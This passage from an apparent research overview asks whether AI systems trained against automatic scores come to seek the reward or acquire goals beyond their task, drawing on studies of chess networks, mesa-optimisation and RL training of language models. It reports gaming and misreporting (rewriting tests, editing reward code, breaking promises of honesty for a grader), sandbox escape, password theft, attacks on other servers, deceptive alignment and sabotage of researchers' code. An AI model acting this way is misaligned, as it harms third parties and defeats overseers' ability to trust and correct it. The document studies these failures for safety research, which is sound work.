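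Under the last two assumptions, an agent that covers a camera becomes a threat to everyone. The interviewers suggest that it could seal its room and hold up pieces of paper. Cohen asks what it would do about a comet. If extra defences reduced the chance of losing the reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent would build them, because its reward doesn't penalise using energy. The same reasoning applies against the suggestion that it would hack its own memory and stop there, since someone might shut it down the next day.

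This step depends heavily on the agent's time horizon. An agent that counts only the reward it receives before six o'clock has no use for a comet defence, but it may still use the piece of paper. Cohen suggests shorter horizons to make the fourth assumption doubtful, and has designed a boxed agent for which the fifth might not hold. In deliberately optimistic estimates, he gives a 30% chance that the fourth assumption fails for at least 30% of the very advanced agents that people build without trying to avoid the problem, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90% of them.

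Cohen's argument concerns an agent that has to discover what its reward depends on. A formal criterion can instead be part of the program. According to Cohen, an agent that already has its reward function needs no model of it, and so wouldn't plan to change it. But if the function takes camera images as input, the agent can gain by controlling the images. Writing the criterion down exactly protects the evaluator's formula but not the data it uses. When the only input is the candidate itself, as when a sorting procedure is scored on how many comparisons it makes, there is no outside data to falsify.

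### A goal about an abstract world

This protection might extend beyond lists and proofs. Imagine a small abstract world with physics much like ours, defined completely by mathematical rules, and an optimiser whose only goal is to build the strongest possible bridge in it. The optimiser's computer is also part of this world and has a fixed speed. People run the world on a server, look at the bridge and build a copy.

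The bridge's strength in the abstract world follows from the rules and the design, just as the number of comparisons follows from a sorting procedure. Editing the server's memory so that the screen shows a stronger bridge does not make the abstract bridge stronger. Unlike the sorting search, the optimiser plans and has a world model, but that model contains girders and rivers, not the server or the people watching.

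The people are the weak point in this picture because they connect the abstract world to the physical one, whatever the abstract world's rules are. They read the screen, decide whether to buy more processors and build what they see. A message hidden in the girders might persuade them to run the optimiser on a bigger machine, which would give it more influence over their simulation.

The reply is that this influence would be useless to the optimiser. A bigger server in our world doesn't add a processor to the abstract world, so the optimiser would waste any effort it spent on a hidden message, and it would discard the idea. An accurate simulation of the optimiser has to discard it too. This seems right if the optimiser compares its options only by their effects in the abstract world and the server follows the rules without error.

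The first condition is hard to guarantee if the optimiser learns its goal from scores. The server would print a score for each bridge, and that score would always have matched the strength of the abstract bridge, so the optimiser would face the same ambiguity as the agent with the box and the camera. An optimiser that has seen only the abstract world is likely to settle on the intended goal, for the reason Cohen gives for chess. This is less likely if its designers first train it on the internet, where it learns about servers and the people who use them.

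People can also create a connection without meaning to. Suppose they look at each bridge, adjust the rules of the abstract world and run the optimiser again. If its goal covers the total strength of all its bridges, a bridge that leads them to weaken gravity in the next run raises the total. The optimiser can then gain by influencing them, like the sorting agent that works on a new list every hour.

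The design also has a practical drawback, because engineers apply many constraints they would struggle to write down. A bridge that is strong in the abstract world may be impossible to repaint or may collect ice, because nobody put paint or ice into the rules. Each detail the designers add makes the bridge more useful but also makes the abstract world more like the real one.

Even a perfect version of this optimiser would run on a physical server, which uses electricity, gives off heat and sends images to a screen. Thompson's evolved circuits had no model of the power-supply wiring but apparently used it anyway. Leaving the server out of an optimiser's model can stop the optimiser from planning to affect the server, but doesn't stop it from having an effect. Engineers can prevent such effects only by changing the machine itself and what it connects to.

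## Would a network trained only on a closed task acquire goals beyond it?

An engineer can write a program that compares bridges only by their strength in an abstract world, but nobody writes a neural network's goal this way. Gradient descent adjusts millions of numbers until the network's outputs score well, and people have to find out afterwards how the network chooses those outputs. So a training score that depends only on chess doesn't by itself show that the network's goal, if it has one, concerns only chess.

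A task is closed if its rules define success without referring to the rest of the world. Chess is closed because checkmate depends on where the pieces stand, and searching for proofs in a formal language is closed because fixed rules decide whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Engineers can train a network on either task starting from random weights and using only positions or formulas. Language models, by contrast, learn about computers and people from human text before anyone trains them to write proofs.

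### When training produces a second optimiser

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through outputs or plans for ones that score well on a standard it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in well but isn't an optimiser in this sense, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, evolution found the habits that help plants survive, but people can also work out plans that didn't come from evolution, such as building a computer.

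A network that runs such a search is called a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", because its search is one level below the training process that produced it. The standard it searches by is its mesa-objective. Programmers choose the training score, but the mesa-objective is whatever standard produced high scores during training, so the two can differ. For example, people often decide not to have children, although evolution selected their ancestors for leaving descendants.

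Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that earns a point for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent whose goal is to reach something red will skilfully find its way to the furniture.

Training doesn't always produce a mesa-optimiser. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so a network has no need to search there. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to become more useful as situations become more varied, and they give a toy model of this. Suppose a task has N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different response. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Producing a network that can do x bits of searching for itself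 costs f(x) bits, and training divides the rest equally among the situations. The network can spend all of its x bits on the situation it currently faces. Each situation therefore receives

(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x,

and training favours the x that makes this total largest. In the table below, P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², both invented for illustration.

| Kinds of situation | Best amount of internal search | Bits per situation | Bits per situation with no internal search |
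|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

In the model, internal search adds almost nothing when there are ten kinds of situation, but when there are a thousand, it is worth spending the whole budget on it. Real situations usually have something in common, so the model overstates the effort of preparing for each one separately. But chess has far too many positions for any network to memorise an answer to each, which is why search is attractive there.

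A preference for simple networks can also make training more likely to produce a network that searches for solutions. A general rule for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze, so training might produce a general maze solver even if it uses only a single maze. Memory also makes search more likely, because a search can store its partial results. A penalty on running time makes search less likely, because rules worked out during training are faster to apply. Gradient descent may also fail to reach a search procedure that would score well, because it moves in small steps and half a search procedure may be useless.

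None of these conditions requires the search to extend beyond the task. A chess network could be a mesa-optimiser that only searches over moves and judges them only by whether they help it win. Hubinger and colleagues do mention one condition that would involve the outside world, which is having to predict people. A network that does this may learn to reason about optimisation, since people optimise, and may reuse that ability. They therefore expect mesa-optimisers to be less likely on tasks where modelling people doesn't help.

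### Planning inside game-playing networks

Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network playing chess well without a separate search program would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine, without the tree search it is normally combined with. The network has 109 million adjustable numbers and chooses a move after a single pass through 15 layers. It learned from the tree searches of an earlier version, and its rating without tree search is above 2600 on the website Lichess.

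In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network that relied only on the current pattern of pieces might have learned that such knight moves tend to be good. If the network instead looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

To test this, the team began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. They made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original position but replaced its internal numbers for one square with those from the changed position. If this made Leela's answer worse, the original numbers for that square had contained information Leela needed.

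The square of White's next move, h4 in the example, mattered far more than most others. Replacing its numbers in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. (The log odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p).) Replacing the numbers for the most influential of the 61 squares with no obvious role in the answer lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

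They also found a component that often moves information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. This pathway depends on one number among about 1.5 million of the same type. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that takes the network's internal numbers as input. It predicted the square of White's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network filled with random numbers.

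These tests are good evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't test whether Leela compares several lines, which it would have to do to count as a mesa-optimiser. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that Leela does consider several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position.

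Look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where Leela's earlier layers favour the right move but its final choice is wrong. The paper attributes these errors to learned habits that override the look-ahead. Describing Leela as searching for winning moves is therefore only partly accurate, because it seems to combine something like a search with many rules of thumb that sometimes override it.

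In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found clearer signs of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. The designers gave the network neither a planning program nor a model of the game. The team trained probes to read two things about each square from the network's internal numbers: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together these predictions formed a plan, which the network extended and corrected as it computed. When the team altered the internal numbers to represent a different plan, the network often carried out that plan.

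All these plans concern moves and boxes, which are what the teams designed their probes to find. A probe for the square h4 wouldn't detect a representation of the computer that Leela runs on. The results therefore don't settle whether a network like this could also have a goal outside its game, and so far both sides have relied mostly on argument.

### The dispute over chess programs

In the discussion under *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, the 2024 report by Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett, a commenter called simon objects that good performance need not produce goals about the real world, and gives chess as an example. A chess network has limited capacity. Any part of it devoted to the world outside chess is unavailable for choosing moves and does not raise the score, so training should remove it. *Chess bots do not have goals* makes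 the same argument, calling neurons used for the real world a waste of computation.

Barnett replies that chess programs lack such goals because they are too weak. If he is right, they are harmless only until they become strong enough to acquire such goals. On simon's account, by contrast, a chess network a thousand times larger than Leela would be just as harmless as Leela.

Barnett's reply is more plausible as a claim about general ability, because a network that can't represent a power cable can't make plans about one. It can't be about weakness at chess, since programs have beaten the best human players for decades without any sign of making such plans. But it isn't clear how more chess training would give a network that general ability. In the discussion under *Chess bots do not have goals*, the staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says they have never heard anyone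 express the belief that a chess program would become dangerous with enough optimisation. They guess that the vast majority of theorem provers are safe too, but can imagine ways of building one that would risk dangerous generalisation.

To have a goal beyond chess, the network would have to represent something outside the game, its mesa-objective would have to depend on that thing, and training would have to leave that dependence in place. Barnett's side of the dispute therefore needs a reason to expect each of these.

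### Does the network represent anything outside its task?

The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied receives the positions of the pieces and a few facts such as whether castling is still legal. If Leela's computer overheats, neither the position nor the best move changes. A representation of the computer's temperature would therefore not help Leela predict anything in its training data. The same is true of a network that receives a list of formulas and suggests the next step in a proof.

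*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that succeeds reliably enough at a sufficiently wide range of goals, including ones that take many steps, must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The proof also shows how to extract this model from the agent's choices. This might seem to imply that a capable network must represent the world even if it was trained only on a closed task.

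Suppose pressing a lever opens a door 30% of the time. A researcher gives the agent the task of pressing the lever ten times, and before it starts, the agent must commit to having the door open either at most k times or more than k times. When k is 2, "more than 2" is the better choice because it succeeds with a probability of about 62%. When k is 3, "at most 3" is better, with a probability of about 65%. A competent agent therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" between k = 2 and k = 3, which shows that it treats the door as opening about three times in ten. This estimate becomes more precise with longer sequences and less precise if the agent makes more mistakes.

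The extracted model represents the environment in which the agent pursues its goals. For a chess player, that environment consists of positions and the moves that change them. For a theorem prover, it consists of formulas and the effects of each proof step. The theorem gives no reason to expect either system to have a model of its server. It assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, and it doesn't apply to agents that consider only the immediate result of each action.

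The theorem also doesn't show where in a network the model is. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth asks for a proof of the stronger claim that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a narrow range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process as distinct parts. Nobody had proved this when he wrote. One commenter describes an algorithm that samples many possible models of the world and improves its plan slightly against each of them. It should reach the same plan as an agent with a separate world model, but it never stores its overall view of the world anywhere in its memory. So failing to find a part of a chess network that represents its server wouldn't completely rule out a dependence on the server.

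The data for a closed task sometimes carry information about the outside world. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network to predict the next character in records of chess games between people. The network represented the players' skill as well as the position of the pieces, because weak and strong players make different moves. The training data did not label skill, which is a property of people and not part of the rules of chess. A network that learns only from games against itself has no such players to model.

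The evaluator's scores can also carry information about the hardware it runs on. Suppose a proof checker stops after ten seconds and counts the proof as a failure. A network trained on its verdicts will learn to avoid steps that take a long time to check. If the server is busiest when the network is working on geometry, the network may learn to write especially short geometry proofs. To do this, it only needs to represent a difference between geometry and algebra, not a server. But its behaviour now depends on a fact about hardware that isn't part of the rules of logic.

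Paul Christiano's *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) describes a stranger way for outside knowledge to enter. It considers a search through all possible programs for ones that predict some sequence of data, giving shorter programs more weight, as AIXI does. A fairly short program could specify the laws of a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might reason that someone elsewhere is using such a search to make important decisions. They could predict that person's data correctly for a long time, which would give their program more influence, and then make a false prediction that served their own interests. The main objection is that running such a program would take an astronomical amount of computation. AIXI's formula ignores running time, but Leela must produce its answer in 15 layers of arithmetic. Christiano's argument is therefore a reason to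 worry about extremely broad searches over programs, and it hardly applies to a chess network.

### Would its goal depend on what it represents?

A network can represent something without having a goal about it. Karvonen's network uses its estimate of a player's skill to predict the next move. It would gain nothing by making the player more skilful, and it has no action that could do so.

Behaviour during training can't establish what a network's goal is. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger describes training a network to reach the end of small mazes, each with a green arrow at the end. A network that learned to reach the end and one that learned to reach the arrow would behave identically in these mazes, but would go to different places in a larger maze with the arrow in the middle. Which one results depends on the inductive biases of training, the tendencies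 that make gradient descent find some networks more readily than others that score equally well.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) later demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right, avoiding monsters and pits, to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made this mistake much rarer. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as an early demonstration that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal.

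The coin and the end of the level are both inside the game, just as the arrow and the end of the maze are inside the maze. A chess network could misgeneralise in the same way, for instance by valuing an exposed enemy king even in the rare positions where attacking it loses. Its goal would differ from winning but would still be about chess. The CoinRun result is good evidence that training can produce the wrong goal, but not that training on a game produces goals about the computer running the game.

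*Chess bots do not have goals* points out that many utility functions look like "trying to win" when the only options are legal moves, and that few of them would also look like trying to win in the real world. This is a fair objection to assuming that the goal will extend to new domains in the most natural way, but it doesn't show which of these functions training selects. The stronger reason to expect a goal confined to chess is that any other goal would have to refer to things outside chess, and the network has had no use for representing them.

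A goal can also extend beyond the current game while still being only about chess. Omohundro's robot resists being unplugged because it wants to win future games. Leela's network receives one position and returns probabilities for the legal moves, and the version in the experiments has no record of earlier positions or games. To prefer winning a hundred games over winning one, it would need some way to connect one game to the next. Hubinger and colleagues mention networks that store information between episodes, which would make this possible, but in 2019 they called such networks completely hypothetical.

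Theorem proving has a more awkward ambiguity, because "the proof is valid" and "the checker accepts the proof" earn the same score as long as the checker works. If a bug makes the checker accept any proof that contains a certain badly formed symbol, training will favour networks that use the symbol, and the scores will then fit only "the checker accepts the proof". This resembles Cohen's example of the box and the camera, and one might conclude that the network has acquired a goal about a physical device.

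But the network can exploit the bug without such a goal, by treating the symbol as one more rule of inference. It would then search for proofs in a slightly different logic, and if engineers repaired the checker, it would keep using the symbol and fail. A network with a goal about the checker would look for a new bug or a way to undo the repair. Both would require it to represent the checker as something that can change, and formulas alone provide little evidence of that. Training therefore selects for exploiting the bug long before the network has any reason to plan to do so.

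### Would training remove the dependence?

simon's argument assumes that training removes whatever doesn't help with the task. Gradient descent does this less thoroughly than the argument suggests. It changes a number in the network only if the change would affect the score. Suppose a connection would become active only if the input mentioned a power cable, and no chess position ever does. The slope of the score with respect to that connection is zero, so the score gives gradient descent no reason to weaken it.

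Two other pressures might remove a useless connection. Gradient descent may repurpose it for chess, gradually destroying its old function. simon's point about limited capacity applies here, though less to a network with a lot of spare capacity. Many training methods also shrink every number slightly towards zero at each step. If each step multiplies an unused number by 0.9998, the number halves about every 3,500 steps and has practically vanished after 100,000. Without either pressure, a useless connection can survive indefinitely.

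This partly supports Barnett's side, because a very large network could keep connections that a small one would have to reuse. But a network trained from scratch starts with random numbers, which have a negligible chance of encoding both an accurate picture of a data centre and a desire to control it. So the main reason to expect no outside goals in a chess network is that training never builds them, and simon's conclusion holds even if training is poor at removing things. This reasoning doesn't apply to a network that already had a detailed picture of the world before it was trained on chess.

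Hubinger describes one way a network could actively keep training from removing its goal. Suppose a network has the goal of reaching green arrows but understands that it is in training and that training rewards reaching the end of the maze. It may go to the end during training, so that training doesn't change its goal, and go to the arrows afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. The better the network does in training, the less training tends to change it, so more training of the same kind might not remove the goal.

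Deceptive alignment requires a network to have learned that training exists, can change its goal and will end. These are facts about the world outside its task. Deceptive alignment could therefore explain how an outside goal survives in a network that has already learned a great deal about the world, but it can't explain how a network that has seen only mazes or chessboards acquires that knowledge.

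A chess network therefore seems very unlikely to acquire a goal beyond chess, and a theorem prover trained only on formulas is nearly as unlikely to acquire one beyond proofs. Greater skill at either task would not change this much, but new inputs would, such as records of human players, a clock reading or a message from the checker explaining why it crashed. Training on any of these can lead the network to represent things that the rules of the task don't require, and an engineer might add them to improve performance without realising that the task had changed.

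### Can a hypothetical world stand in for the real one?

Gillen accepts that people can define success in chess and formal theorem proving without mentioning the future of the real world, but thinks the most valuable tasks are different. Nobody knows how to define a cure for cancer except by its results, such as a patient who is alive, healthy and not traumatised by the treatment. A system that can reliably produce these results has to overcome obstacles that its designers didn't foresee, so Gillen expects it to choose its actions for their effects in the world.

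A task's difficulty doesn't determine whether it is closed. Gillen and Barnett list the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem beside the Apollo programme as an example of work on the scale they have in mind. A machine can check a formal proof of the theorem line by line, however long the proof took to find, but to check a plan for a Moon landing it would need some account of rockets and the Moon. Gillen and Barnett add that an AI doing mathematics would also have to communicate complicated results to people. If the AI's score depends on whether readers feel they have understood, its mathematical work is no longer a closed task.

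The report calls a goal consequentialist if knowing the future state is enough to tell whether the goal was achieved, and knowing the actions that led there adds nothing. Checkmate meets this definition because the final position shows whether it has been achieved, whatever the earlier moves were. The report applies the definition to states of the real world, but a system can plan very effectively for outcomes when the only states it compares are positions on a board.

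simon's answer builds on this. A designer could score an engineering system by what its designs would achieve in a hypothetical world, much as a simulator scored the first chip layouts. The system would reason about consequences, but only hypothetical ones. Gillen asks why this would be any simpler for the system, since predicting a detailed hypothetical world seems to take as much computation as predicting the real one. simon replies that the system would have less to predict. To design a fusion reactor, it has to predict how hot gas behaves in a magnetic field, but not who will read the design, whether they will be persuaded or what they will do to the system afterwards.

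The protection weakens as the hypothetical world becomes more like ours. simon warns against a reactor simulation that includes detailed political risks, such as people trying to prevent construction. The best plan in that simulation might outmanoeuvre the protesters, and it might work just as well on real protesters if somebody followed it. The system would still gain nothing from the reactor actually being built, but it would have learned to represent people and treat them as obstacles, which it would never have learned from simulating only the gas and the magnets.

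Nobody has a simulation of cancer accurate enough to use this way. Researchers could train a model on medical records, stop training it, and use it to search for promising treatments. Some of the results would exploit errors in the model, as the noisy chips exploited the clock, so doctors would have to test them. If the test results were used for further training, the system's score would again depend on what happened to real patients and on what doctors chose to record about them.

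Gillen describes a system of this kind as a consequentialist agent that is a little detached from reality, because it can't learn about or consider obstacles that its designers left out of its model. He regards the ability to deal with new obstacles as the main thing that would make such an AI useful, and far more important than reducing computation. In a later comment on the report, he says he now prefers to frame the argument in terms of beliefs, because certain tasks require true beliefs about reality. That version is easier to defend, since a system that plans real experiments has to represent things outside any closed task, but it leaves open whether the system's goal would depend on those things.

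simon's proposal therefore works best when people do the experiments themselves and the network only suggests what to try. A laboratory could use a closed network to propose molecules that bind to a particular protein, provided it had a good enough formula for binding. Its chemists would still have to discover that the best molecule damages the liver, and then write the liver into the formula before the next search.

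## Do language models trained on automatic scores come to seek the score?

A language model learns about laboratories, livers and computer servers before anyone gives it a score. It does this in the first stage of its training, called pretraining, by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. That text includes server manuals, the code of automatic tests, news about AI companies and arguments about whether AI systems will cheat. Later training only has to connect this knowledge to the model's choices.

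The main reason to expect that a chess network has no goals about the outside world therefore doesn't apply to a language model. But this knowledge alone doesn't give a language model such goals, just as knowledge about volcanoes doesn't give it the goal of making them erupt.

### How the training works

Companies now teach language models to write code and do mathematics largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. According to the Hindustan Times article *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it*, the model attempts the same task hundreds of times, and training reinforces every step of each successful attempt. These steps include the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), the commands it runs and the answer it submits. Because the program checks only the final result, training reinforces cheating that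 passes the check as strongly as honest work.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts to repair a faulty program. In eight it tries to find the fault, and three of these pass the tests. In the other two it rewrites the tests to accept anything, and both pass. A common method, which Li and colleagues used for their kernels, then subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. The average and standard deviation here are both 0.5, so each pass gets an "advantage" of 1 and each failure gets −1. Gradient descent makes the words and commands in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, and the process repeats with a new batch of tasks.

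The two cheating attempts have an average advantage of 1, while the eight honest ones average −0.25. Cheating is therefore ahead by 1.25. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a formula from population genetics to predict how fast such a behaviour spreads. If π is the behaviour's share of attempts, g is its lead and k is a constant for the training method, then each batch raises the log odds of the behaviour by about

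2kgπ(1 − π).

With k = 0.4, one batch adds 0.16 to the log odds of cheating, which takes its share from 20% to about 23%.

The factor π(1 − π) makes rare behaviours spread slowly, because training can only reinforce behaviours the model produces. If 2kg stays at 1, the formula gives the following waiting times.

| Share of attempts at the start | Batches until the share reaches half |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13 |
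| 1% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 |

In the report, a behaviour's initial share and its lead together predicted how it would change more accurately than its initial share alone. This helps explain why pretraining matters so much. A network that starts from random numbers practically never works out what its checker tests for, so training has no such behaviour to reinforce. A language model has been trained on text about people who game exams, and may do something similar in its first thousand attempts.

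### Two views of what reward does

The formula applies to any recurring behaviour, whatever its cause. A model might rewrite tests out of habit, or because it seeks the reward and has worked out that rewriting them will bring it. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether reinforcement learning tends to produce habits or reward-seeking.

One view is that training favours whatever gets the most reward, and that a model capable enough to understand its training will get the most by aiming at reward directly. Cohen's argument about the box and the camera is an example of this view. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern defends a related position, that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms optimise for reward.

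In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner takes the opposite view. Turner describes reward as a signal that changes the network's parameters, strengthening whatever computation led up to it. If a model receives reward for repairing a program, the computation just beforehand was about the program, so training strengthens a disposition to repair programs. The model need not come to want the reward, or even represent it. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly, without having it learn a model of its environment.

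Some of this dispute comes from confusing what the training algorithm selects for with what the trained model's own objective is. The algorithm does select for reward, but the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't determine whether the model also has reward as its mesa-objective, the standard it uses in its own search.

Turner's account of how reward works explains how reward could become a goal in a language model, though he is right that this doesn't happen automatically. If the chain of thought in a successful attempt includes the guess that the hidden test checks only the format of the answer, training strengthens the tendency to make such guesses, even if the guess didn't cause the success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a small artificial policy repeatedly with the same reward function, varying only how common a trait was at the start and how closely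 it correlated with output quality. Traits correlated with high reward became more common, and those correlated with low reward became rarer.

The two views predict different responses when a model learns that graders have changed their preferences. A model that seeks reward should change its behaviour at once, before any further training, whereas a habit should persist. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes such a habit in Claude, Anthropic's language model, which tends to open its answers like clickbait even after a user has complained a hundred times.

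### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on checkpoints of OpenAI's model o3. The checkpoints are copies of the model saved at different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

The team changed what the checkpoints believed by training them on invented documents. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including news articles, company style guides and meeting transcripts, and the team then trained the checkpoint to predict their text, as in pretraining. Putting the same claims in a prompt might have failed, because the model could have disbelieved them or realised it was being tested. The documents described what somebody preferred but not how AI models responded, so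 that the checkpoint couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

Most of these preferences were trivial. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a shorter expression called a comprehension, and either is acceptable. If a model reads that graders reward comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be seeking the reward, but it may also have assumed that users like comprehensions too. In an early trial, the team saw a similar problem when they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and started writing comprehensions.

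They therefore set two preferences against each other. In one copy of the checkpoint, the documents had graders preferring comprehensions and users preferring loops, and in the other copy they had the reverse. The measure is the gap

log odds of R₁ − log odds of R₂,

where R₁ is how often the first copy writes comprehensions and R₂ is how often the second does. A model that writes comprehensions from habit has a gap of zero. The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the user. To check the method, the team trained three models to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and on short programming tasks it identified the right one each time.

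Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3's average gap in favour of the grader tended to rise during training, though the amount varied by task. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership. This difference is hard to explain by the model simply becoming more responsive to documents, since that should have affected all the pairs.

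The team also tested a more important choice, in which the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Promise broken when graders reward completing the task | Promise broken when graders reward honesty | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

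The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so learning that graders reward completing the task made little difference. The opposite documents had a larger effect, making it keep its promise nine times in ten. Its honesty seems to have depended on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model much more honest. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty had this effect by itself.

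They also compared OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The cheating version moved towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. So learning one way of cheating seems to make a model more responsive to graders in general.

These results go against the strongest reading of Turner's essay, on which reward leaves behind only habits, because a habit of writing loops doesn't reverse when a model reads a style guide. They are compatible with the weaker reading, that training produces reward-seeking only when the reasoning it reinforces already includes reasoning about the grader. The o3 checkpoints' training did reinforce such reasoning. On tests designed to elicit it, the checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of their transcripts. In one example, which the team picked for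 its clarity, the user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model gave an even number.

A model can also respond to its grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents graders internally. When researchers weakened that representation by changing the model's internal numbers, the model's behaviour shifted and it earned less reward in training.

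The method can fail when the model recognises it. One model reasoned that graders would reward it for siding with users, so its gap would favour users even though it was seeking the grader's approval. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that users would prefer. OpenAI has also reported that models' awareness of being evaluated has affected the results of alignment tests. A small gap is therefore weaker evidence than a large one, particularly in newer models.

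### What else changes when a model learns to cheat

In an early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, beginning with flattery. In a small share of later trials, the model edited the code that calculated its own reward. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its tasks were artificial and today's models are far more capable.

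MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) took a pretrained model, used invented documents or prompts to teach it ways of exploiting tests, and trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic used for its own models. The model learned to exploit the tests, as they expected. It also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about malicious goals. When they used it as a coding assistant, it tried to sabotage their work, including the code for the study. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

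A desire for reward doesn't explain all of this, since sabotaging the researchers' code earned the model nothing. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a similar result. Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general, recommending theft and praising Hitler. Training seems to have changed what sort of character the model imitated. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a cybersecurity class, the model learned to write it without changing in other ways.

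Anthropic's next study found a narrower effect. For *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be exploitable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for training at a company that makes little effort to prevent cheating. They tested the model, which they named Hacker-Opus, in simulations of recent security incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face examined in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

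In these simulations Hacker-Opus broke out of its isolated environment, stole passwords and attacked other companies' computers to get an answer key, even after describing those computers as real. In one of them, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered planting a malicious dataset but stopped for ethical reasons, and Hacker-Opus carried out an attack anyway. It was also willing to alter its own reward function, and gave advice on making biological weapons when doing so would satisfy a grader. The checkpoint the team started from never made an unauthorised attack, which is good evidence that the training caused this behaviour.

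But when there was no clear grader, and no reward to gain from misbehaving, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot and refused to escape onto the internet, but a prompt saying that its work would be graded could get it to do such things. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself, or sought reward beyond the current episode (the stretch of activity over which training adds up the reward).

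The lack of self-preservation fits with the short horizon, since an agent that doesn't value later rewards gains nothing by keeping itself running to earn them. But a short horizon does much less to protect everyone else, because an agent can attack another company's server well before its episode ends.

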